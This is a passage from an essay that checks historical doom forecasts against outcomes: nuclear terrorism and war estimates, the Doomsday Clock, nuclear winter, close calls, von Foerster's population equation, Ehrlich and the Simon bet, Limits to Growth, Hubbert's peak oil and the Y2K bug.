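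Scouras also collected individual estimates of the chance that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb. No terrorist has done so, and the last column gives the probability of no detonation implied by each forecast.

| Forecaster | Year | Estimate | Probability it gave to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Allison | 2004 | More likely than not, on America, within a decade | Under 50% |
| William Perry | 2004 | 50–50 within a decade | 50% |
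| David Albright | 2005 | Less than 1% in ten years | Over 99% |
| Matthew Bunn | 2007 | 29% within a decade | 71% |
| Richard Garwin | 2007 | 10–20% a year, on a US or European city | 80–90% for one year, 11–35% for ten |

Albright gave the highest probability to a decade without an attack, which is what happened, but that outcome favours his estimate over Bunn's by only about 1.4 to 1. The lack of an attack counts much more strongly against the estimate from Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk had stayed at the 20 percent a year he mentioned to Congress, the chance of getting from 2007 to 2026 without an attack would have been about 1.4 percent. A writer for Arms Control Wonk (2007) did a similar calculation at the time and thought the true risk was about ten times lower. Garwin's testimony, however, was about the next year only, and he added that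 the risk could be 10 percent.

Scouras notes that the intuitive estimates tend to settle at 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that people can't judge this risk precisely. Neither these forecasts nor Lugar's question about an attack is an end-of-world prediction, since one bomb in one city would be terrible but almost all of humanity would survive it.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known symbol of nuclear danger, gives neither a date nor a probability. It is a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for catastrophe. It first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight, on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that time because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine's editor,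 Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and made every later change until his death in 1973. A committee has set the clock since then. In 1991 it moved the hand back to seventeen minutes, outside the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn.

On 27 January 2026 the committee set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes this to a renewed arms race, climate change, biological dangers and AI, and to leaders' failure to cooperate on any of them. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

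The Doomsday Clock measures a panel's opinion about whether the world is becoming more or less dangerous. Nobody can score its accuracy, because nobody has defined what a minute means. Scouras asks, for example, whether the probability of catastrophe at ten minutes is half the probability at five. Midnight stood for nuclear war until 2007, when the panel added climate change and new technologies, so settings from 1953 and 2026 don't describe the same danger. The Clock also can't register a short crisis. It stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight.

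*It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a column in Scientific American, complained that the Clock "doesn't actually measure anything" and that, with three minutes left, the panel would soon have to count in seconds, which it began doing in 2020. The Bulletin says in a Q&A reposted by Middle East Transparent that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool", so critics who count each setting as a failed prediction are mistaken. They have a better case against some of the statements published with the Clock. In 1953 the magazine announced that after "only a few more swings of the pendulum" atomic explosions would strike midnight for Western civilisation. That sounds like a forecast, but a poor one, because it is too vague to be given a deadline.

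### The cobalt bomb

In the first years after Hiroshima, many people assumed that the blasts in a nuclear war would be enough to destroy civilisation. Blasts could kill enormous numbers of people but could not reach everyone. For a nuclear war to cause human extinction, something would have to spread the harm to places where no bomb had fallen.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, described on American radio in February 1950 how hydrogen bombs could cause human extinction. A hydrogen bomb releases a flood of neutrons. If its makers surrounded it with ordinary cobalt, the cobalt would absorb neutrons and turn into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays, and the explosion would scatter it as dust. This dust would stay dangerous much longer than ordinary fallout. Radiation from ordinary fallout drops to about a thousandth of its first-hour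 level within two weeks, so people can wait in a shelter for the worst to pass. Cobalt-60 takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity and more than fifty to fall to a thousandth, so nobody could store enough food to wait it out.

Landau-Taylor accepts that an even covering of fallout would kill everyone outside shelters, but he objects that weather spreads fallout so unevenly that covering the whole globe is effectively impossible. Szilard was warning about a weapon that somebody could build, and nobody has built an arsenal of them, so the condition for his claim has never been met. The idea spread into fiction and popular belief, where many people took it as a description of what any nuclear war would do. They were mistaken about the weapons that existed.

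### Nuclear winter

A different mechanism replaced radiation in the 1980s. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in Science that became known as TTAPS, after their initials. They argued that smoke from burning cities could do more harm than the bombs. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, fuel stores and forests.
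2. Burning oil, plastics and buildings give off black soot, which absorbs sunlight very well.
3. The heat of the fires carries the soot upwards. Some of it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and sunlight warms the soot and lifts it further.
4. The soot spreads around the hemisphere and blocks sunlight, so the ground becomes dark and cold.
5. Crops fail for one or more seasons, and people starve in countries that no bomb has hit.

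TTAPS covered the physics in the first four steps. For wars of several thousand megatons, the model gave land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could bring freezing weather in summer if the bombs fell on large cities. A companion paper on the biological effects, led by Paul Ehrlich, said that human extinction could not be excluded, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it.

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included both and found much milder cooling. In Foreign Affairs in 1986, they wrote that the theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected serious damage to farming. Other climate scientists had thus undermined the strongest claim in less than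 three years, without a war to test it.

In January 1991, Sagan made a forecast that events could test. As Iraqi forces prepared to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of Asia. The Iraqis lit more than 600 wells, and the fires burned for months. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Gulf, but it did not damage Asia's harvests, because most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon fell or washed out. Sagan later admitted the error in print.

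The failure in Kuwait is evidence against step 3 and against the judgement of a scientist who had publicly overestimated it. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, because hundreds of separate wells don't release heat the way a single fire covering many square kilometres might. Landau-Taylor adds that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 vanished from the stratosphere much faster than nuclear winter models predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues did report in Science in 2019 that the smoke lasted 40 percent less time than a standard model had calculated, but they also found that sunlight had lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, much as the theory requires.

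More recent models still give different results. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues added 150 million tonnes of soot to a modern climate model, which produced global cooling of 7 to 8 °C that lasted for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves for a war between India and Pakistan. They found that little soot reached the stratosphere and the effect on climate was small. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Both groups accept that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, and they disagree mainly about the first three steps.

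In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review that Congress had requested. It covered each step from the choice of targets to the effects on ecosystems and society. The review found large uncertainties, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and called for more research. Its findings do not justify treating nuclear winter as either established or debunked.

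Even the grimmest recent estimates fall short of extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, leaving about three billion alive. Such a war might well cause civilisation to collapse, but anyone predicting extinction would also have to explain why no group would survive anywhere, including in places such as New Zealand that have few targets, mild seas and plenty of food.

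The claim that a full nuclear war would wipe out humanity is thus doubtful, but it is not a failed prediction, because there has been no such war. Attlee's claim about bombing failed because its condition was met and the predicted result did not follow. Researchers can test single steps of the nuclear claim, as they did with the Kuwait fires, but they can't test the whole claim without a full nuclear war.

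### What the missing war shows

Forecasts that a nuclear war will happen are different, because each year without one is evidence against them. The strength of that evidence depends on the forecast probability. The table below compares three forecasts of nuclear war within a decade. Like the earlier example about AI, the third column starts by treating the forecast and zero risk as equally likely. The last column assumes the same risk in every decade from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026.

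| Forecast for one decade | Chance of no war if it is right | Belief in it after one quiet decade | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 70% | 41% | 6% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |

One quiet decade almost rules out the 99 percent forecast but is only weak evidence against the other two. Snow and the four certain experts in Lugar's survey made roughly the 99 percent forecast. Evidence against the 30 percent forecast builds up slowly. Anyone who thinks the risk was 30 percent a decade throughout the nuclear age has to believe that humanity was very lucky, whereas a risk of 10 percent a decade requires hardly any luck. The engineer Martin Hellman's estimate doesn't require much luck either. He put the yearly chance of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to nuclear use at between 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and at the upper figure the chance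 of 77 quiet years is 46 percent.

The real risk varied over time and was presumably much higher in 1962 than in 1992. Some of the decline may be due to people who took the warnings seriously. A forecast of 30 percent for the 1960s alone could have been reasonable.

### Close calls

Counting the years without nuclear war treats a year in which war nearly broke out the same as a year in which nothing happened. Close calls help distinguish the two. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. The incident became widely known only in 2002, as Scouras relates.

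In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. UnHerd calls this the most disturbing explanation of Russell's error, since it means he was almost right. In 1995 the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to respond.

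Scouras argues that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings like these were probably more likely to start a nuclear war than the deliberate surprise attack that Cold War planners worried about most. This supports Snow's reasoning but not his timetable. It also means that people who watched only the two governments' policies could have missed much of the danger.

It is difficult to estimate the risk of nuclear war from a close call, however. The same incident is evidence that something went badly wrong and that a safeguard, whether a rule or a sensible officer, worked. Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion if he had passed the warning on. Even the people who managed the Cuban crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it had been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at "between one out of three and even", while McGeorge Bundy, his national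 security adviser, in 1988 put the risk of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. The chance of getting through ten equally dangerous crises would be under 2 percent by Kennedy's estimate and about 90 percent at Bundy's upper figure.

Close calls therefore make the moderate forecasts seem more reasonable than the absence of nuclear war alone would suggest, but they can't show which of those forecasts was right. They are also much weaker evidence about extinction than about war. A single torpedo might not have led to a full nuclear exchange, a full exchange might not have put enough soot into the stratosphere to ruin the world's harvests, and a global famine would probably have left survivors. Even if Kennedy was right about the odds of war in October 1962, the odds of human extinction were far lower.

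## Predictions of famine, overpopulation and exhausted resources

Predictions about food, population and raw materials are easier to check than predictions about nuclear war, because governments count people, harvests and barrels of oil every year. Many go back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply until hunger, disease or war cuts it back. After 1945, death rates fell quickly in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, and many scientists thought population would soon outgrow the food supply. Four of the best-known forecasts came with an equation, a computer model or a figure, so we can look for the assumption that failed in each.

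### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in the journal Science, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

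In the simplest model of population growth, the growth rate (births minus deaths per person each year) stays constant, so the population doubles at regular intervals. For most species the rate falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space, and growth levels off. Von Foerster and his students supposed that the human growth rate rises with population instead, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at growing food and fighting disease. If the rate rises roughly in proportion to the population, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the population reaches infinity on a definite date.

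They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. The table sets its results beside the United Nations' figures, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
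| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For about thirty years, the real population was slightly above the doomsday formula's prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to around 1993 in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). The formula implies growth of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. Real growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had dropped below the formula's rate by the late 1970s, some fifteen years before the total population fell below the formula's prediction.

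In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which recommends this on its last page. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady, and estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, although the population is still growing, partly because the large generations born earlier are having children.

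The authors clearly did not mean the date literally. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Cohen pointed out, and the paper gives the year an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that under the formula the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. The paper also runs the equation backwards, which puts the first human, a "hypothetical Adam", 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Its most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". But under the formula, the population doesn't reach one person per square metre of land until about eleven hours before it becomes infinite.

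It's harder to say how serious they were about the danger. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes von Foerster as a trained magician who defended the article in the letters pages of *Science* and never admitted to joking. His papers show that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to rewrite it when he learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who talked to von Foerster about the paper, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its tone was tongue-in-cheek but its purpose was serious. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model can't predict a system that adapts, and that people should limit population growth before the planet's limits stopped it.

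The paper's subtitle also makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, but growth slowed. People who list the paper as a case of scientists expecting the world to end in 2026 overlook both this condition and the joke.

### *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne opened *The Population Bomb* (1968), which had only his name on the cover, with the claim that the battle to feed all of humanity was over. They predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes anyone began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

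Historians' estimates of famine deaths in the 1970s add up to a few million, many of them in Cambodia and Bangladesh, where tyranny, war and floods were major causes. Ehrlich's figure was therefore dozens of times too high. A broader count would add small children who died of infections because they were malnourished, which could bring the total to tens of millions. But such deaths were already common before 1968, and the book predicted that conditions would get much worse, whereas the world's death rate fell during the 1970s.

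His fear had a reasonable starting point. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country depended on imported American wheat. Other writers were equally pessimistic. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967) argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries it could not save, and counted India among them. Ehrlich praised the plan.

Ehrlich wrongly assumed that harvests in poor countries could not rise quickly. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed short-stemmed wheat that could take heavy doses of fertiliser without growing tall and falling over. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich could have avoided the mistake by taking seriously an invention that farmers were already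 planting, though in 1968 it was fair to doubt how far it would spread.

The Ehrlichs defended the book in a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They conceded that its scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, because they had underestimated how resilient the world's food system was. They also wrote that its most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic about the future", since it said little about dangers such as climate change. Some defenders say the alarm helped prevent the predicted famines. Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, told the Guardian in 2018 that civilisation was almost certain to collapse within the next few decades.

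The concession about timing is larger than it seems, because the recommended policy depended on the date. Predicting a famine in the 1970s is different from predicting one at some later time, and a government that had acted on the first prediction would have cut off food aid to people who turned out to be able to feed themselves.

### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich had also said that if he were a gambler he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon offered to bet with him on something easier to measure. Simon argued that when a material becomes scarce its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or switch to something else. He expected raw materials to get cheaper in the long run.

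On 29 September 1980, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost 58 percent of its real value.

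People have often treated this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested that by calculating the outcome of every ten-year bet on the same metals between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the 98 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst decades. Prices also depend on wars, recessions, cartels and speculation, which have little to do with how much metal is left.

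The 98 bets overlap heavily, though. A bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with a bet starting in 1951, so the series contains only about ten separate decades. In an earlier study cited by Kiel and colleagues, McClintick and Emmett examined each decade of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of the ten, as well as a bet over the whole century. With so few independent trials, the difference between 61 percent and 50 percent doesn't mean much.

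Other writers changed the terms and got different winners.

| Study | How it ran the bet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Prices adjusted for inflation, ten-year bets | Ehrlich wins 61.2% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Prices adjusted for inflation, 25-year bets | Ehrlich wins 59.0% |
| HumanProgress | Prices measured in hours of work | Simon wins 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work, leaving out years when the US was at war | Simon wins 69.9% |

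HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* followed the original contract in leaving out the war years, since the contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended. But it departed from the contract by measuring prices in hours of work, whereas Simon and Ehrlich bet on prices adjusted for inflation. Prices in hours of work show whether people can afford more metal than before, and they favour Simon because wages have grown faster than other prices. *Better lucky than good* (2022), a paper in Ecological Economics, analysed the bet as a financial trade, using what each man could have known in 1980. It concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals and amounts carefully.

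Simon was therefore probably lucky in his decade. But Ehrlich's average winnings would have been small. Kiel and colleagues calculated his average return as 10.5 percent over ten years, or about 1 percent a year, and only 13.8 percent over twenty-five. Prices would rise much faster if the world were running out of metal. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* quotes an analysis which found that the five metals cost about as much as in 1900, with chromium a possible exception, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as it did then and 250 times as much nickel. This longer record is much better evidence for Simon's view than the result of the bet.

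Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered to bet Simon that fifteen trends, such as rising temperatures, shrinking tropical forests and less farmland per person, would each get worse over ten years. Simon refused because the list measured the state of the environment and his claims were only about human welfare. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen. So Ehrlich could be right that people were damaging the environment even though he was wrong that they were about to starve.

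### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more careful, and people often remember it for predictions it does not contain. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. They built a computer model called World3.

World3 consists of stocks, flows and feedbacks. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. The main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. A feedback is a loop in which a change in a stock leads to further changes in the same stock. Some loops speed growth up, as when factories produce goods that are used to build more factories. Others slow it down, as when less food per person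 causes more deaths, which leaves fewer people to feed. The slowing loops often work only after a delay, so population and industry can overshoot the level the planet can support.

The authors ran the model with different assumptions, and each run is a scenario. In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970, and the starting stock of resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The run goes as follows:

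1. Industry grows exponentially and uses up the richest ores and most accessible fuels first.
2. Extracting what remains takes a larger and larger share of industrial capital.
3. Too little is left over to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output starts to fall early in the twenty-first century.
4. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and machines, so food production falls as well.
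5. Death rates rise, and after some decades the population declines.

In a run with twice the stock of resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology postponed the decline but did not prevent it. Only runs in which people also limited births and industrial growth reached a stable state.

The authors concluded from these runs that, if the trends of 1970 continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. That is a conditional prediction of collapse by about 2072, though billions of people are still alive at the end of the standard run. The authors called their graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word".

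The claim that they predicted the end of oil by the early 1990s comes from a table of known reserves. If reserves would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, they will last

ln(1 + r × s) / r

years. For oil, s was 31 and r was 0.039, which gives 20 years. The next column assumed five times as much oil and gave 50 years. The authors included it to show that a huge discovery buys surprisingly little time if demand grows exponentially, and they did not expect known reserves to stay the same.

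But even the 50 years have now passed, and the world still has plenty of oil. The table listed known reserves of 455 billion barrels. Since 1970 the world has used roughly 1.5 trillion, and companies and governments still report more than 1.5 trillion in proven reserves. Consumption has also grown by less than 2 percent a year instead of 3.9, because high prices in the 1970s led people to drive smaller cars and power companies to burn other fuels. President Carter's 1977 warning about proven reserves used the same kind of calculation. He made it conditional on demand continuing to rise by 5 percent a year, but critics who quote him usually leave that out.

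Several researchers have compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with what happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, reported in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington, a Dutch researcher, repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and found that they most closely matched two other scenarios, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops within a couple of decades in both, but the first ends in collapse and the second in a milder decline.

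These matches are weaker support than they look, because the scenarios stay close together until about now. Nearly all of them show population, industry and pollution rising from 1970 to 2020, as would almost any sensible forecast. The model's distinctive prediction is a turning point, and the world as a whole has not yet seen a lasting fall in industrial output or food per person.

Critics attacked World3's assumptions from the start. A team at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that the model no longer produces a collapse if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve a little every year. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the model had no prices, so nothing in it prompted people to save a material as it became scarce. The modellers had allowed technology to improve, but only in single jumps with a ceiling. The Sussex team's assumption of endless improvement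 is no better established, since nobody knows whether improvement can continue for another century. But the team did show that the collapse depended on an assumption the modellers had chosen, and that the data of 1972 did not require it.

### Hubbert's curve and peak oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the most successful forecast of the four. In March 1956 he told a meeting of oil engineers in San Antonio, Texas, that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970.

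Hubbert reasoned that the production of any finite resource starts at zero, ends at zero and must rise and fall in between. The total area under the curve of yearly production has to equal all the oil that anyone will ever extract. In 1956 he drew the curve by hand. He later described it with the logistic equation, an S-shaped curve that ecologists use for populations with limited food. If Q is the amount extracted so far and U is the total that will ever be extracted, yearly production P is

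P = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

where k sets how fast production grows in the early years. When little oil has gone, the last term is close to 1 and production grows exponentially. As Q approaches U, the last term shrinks towards zero. Production is highest when exactly half the oil has gone.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on U. Hubbert used two estimates of U for the United States. With 150 billion barrels, he predicted a peak around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, about 17 percent above his higher curve, and then fell for most of the next four decades. Many people in the industry had thought him far too pessimistic, so the result was impressive, even though only the higher estimate gave the right date.

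His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He took U, the total amount of oil that would ever be extracted, to be 1,250 billion barrels, and predicted that production would peak in about 2000 at around 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world passed that rate in the late 1960s, was producing more than twice as much in 2000, and has now extracted more than 1,250 billion barrels. Production of oil and other liquid fuels averaged over 100 million barrels a day in 2025, or more than 36 billion a year.

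Then the American forecast failed too. Geologists had long known that shale, a dense rock, contained oil that would not flow into an ordinary well. From about 2008, companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it open with water and sand at high pressure, and high oil prices made this worth the expense. American production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008, passed its 1970 record in 2018, and reached about 13.6 million in 2025. A logistic curve with Hubbert's total of 200 billion barrels and a 1970 peak of 3 billion barrels a year gives about 1.1 million barrels a day for 2025, a twelfth of actual production.

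Hubbert's defenders answer, with some justification, that he was forecasting conventional oil, the kind that flows into an ordinary well. Conventional production in the United States outside Alaska has never regained its 1970 level, and the International Energy Agency has reported that the world's conventional crude peaked in the late 2000s. But oil from other sources serves the same uses. Hubbert's American curve holds up well as a forecast of geology but failed as a forecast of scarcity, because U depends on price and technique, which change, as well as on what is in the ground.

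Hubbert, whose 1956 paper was titled *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, thought nuclear power could replace oil for thousands of years, and he did not expect civilisation to end when oil declined. Later writers predicted catastrophe. The engineer Richard Duncan argued that permanent blackouts would begin around 2012 and that industrial civilisation would end by about 2030. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker, argued in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) that Saudi Arabia's production was at or near its peak. He bet a journalist $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010. It averaged about $80, and Saudi Arabia has since produced more than it did in 2005.

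### What the forecasters left out

Where these forecasts went wrong, they had assumed that something would stay constant when people had reasons to change it. Ehrlich assumed roughly constant harvests, Hubbert assumed a fixed amount of recoverable oil, and the table in *The Limits to Growth* assumed fixed reserves and a constant growth rate of demand. Farmers, drillers and drivers responded to hunger or high prices by adopting new techniques, finding substitutes and using less. Von Foerster, by contrast, correctly assumed that technology would keep up with population, but his equation didn't account for parents deciding to have smaller families.

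Forecasters who now predict a shortage by extending a trend deserve little trust unless they explain why prices and inventions won't change it. The failed predictions tell us less about dangers that leave no time for a response. Birth rates took two decades or more to fall far enough to make von Foerster's curve wrong, and American drillers took nearly four to reverse the decline in oil production that began in 1970. Throughout that time, people could see prices, harvests and family sizes changing and adjust a little each year.

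Very few of these claims were about extinction. Only von Foerster and his students gave a date for the end of humanity, and they chose the day because it was von Foerster's birthday. Ehrlich mainly predicted mass death. One of the three scenarios in *The Population Bomb* ends in a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors, but he offered the scenarios as possibilities. *The Limits to Growth* described a collapse that could still happen by its deadline, and Hubbert described a change of fuel.

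## Disasters that may have been prevented by the warning

Some defenders of *The Population Bomb* say that the famines it predicted never came because warnings like it frightened people into preventing them. If they are right, critics who rely on premise 1 are counting some successful warnings as failed predictions.

In a 1936 article on unintended consequences, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a public prediction can lead people to act in ways that change the outcome. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would collect in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Merton thought socialist preaching had encouraged workers to form unions and bargain together, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", though most writers now call it a self-defeating prediction. A forecast can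 defeat itself only if people have some control over the outcome, which they do not have over the orbit of Halley's comet.

The preparedness paradox is a related mistake that people make after a disaster. Those who prepared well suffer little damage, and they conclude from this that they needn't have prepared.

"It failed because we acted" can excuse any failed prediction. In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a parable about a German town where, just before the year 1000, a rumour spread that the new era would bring rats to the public buildings. The town hired rat preventers, no rats appeared, and the town's leaders complained that they had paid a fortune when there were no rats. The preventers could have replied that the absence of rats proved how good they were. Dorothy Martin gave much the same answer when she announced that her group's light had cancelled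 the flood she had predicted.

Anyone who claims that action prevented a disaster therefore needs separate evidence for it. Four kinds are useful:

1. **A known mechanism.** Scientists or engineers can show, step by step, how the harm would have come about.
2. **A record of repairs.** People found particular faults and fixed them, and similar faults caused trouble where nobody fixed them.
3. **A comparison.** Places that did less to prepare suffered more.
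4. **A checked model.** A model of the world without the action produces the disaster, and the same model gives the right answer for the world as it is.

People may have averted a disaster even if one of these kinds of evidence is missing. The evidence also has to match the severity of the claim, because repairs that prevented billing errors did not necessarily prevent the collapse of society.

### The Y2K bug

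Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give the age of someone born in 1965 as 34 in 1999 (99 − 65), but as −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). It might then stop, reject the record or pass a wrong answer to another program. This was called the Y2K ("year 2000") bug.

The New York Review of Books described the solution as straightforward in concept, since programmers only had to find every two-digit year and expand it to four digits. But the work was huge and tedious because dates were buried throughout the programs. A cheaper fix, called "windowing", kept the two digits but made the program treat 00 to 29, for example, as the 2000s and all other years as the 1900s.

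Nobody seriously disputed that this fault existed in software, but there was much more doubt about embedded chips, the microchips inside machines such as lifts, medical devices and power-station controls. The world had up to 50 billion of these chips, and nobody knew how many depended on the date.

Predictions about the Year 2000 computer bug ranged from wrong bills to the end of civilisation. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 percent. Gary North, a Christian writer, expected banks and power grids to fail and society to break down. People who agreed with North abbreviated "the end of the world as we know it" to TEOTWAWKI.

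Nobody knows exactly how much governments and companies spent on Y2K repairs. John Koskinen, who coordinated the work for President Clinton, said in an interview in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that he thought about $200 billion worldwide was more realistic than the larger figures in circulation. About half of that was American. Other estimates reached $500 billion. Some of the money bought new computers that organisations would have needed within two or three years anyway, so the alarm itself cost less than these totals.

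### What broke in 2000

After the date change, Bennett's committee, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected hundreds of reports of computer trouble. The committee wrote in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that it could not verify each one or be sure that the date had caused the trouble. A ground station for American spy satellites failed, $50 million of payments for elderly patients' health care arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. In one of the worst cases, discovered later, software at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and about 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

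Some of these reports are good evidence that repairs worked, because they compare users of the same product. Shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade lost access to its accounts. Air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan for the same reason.

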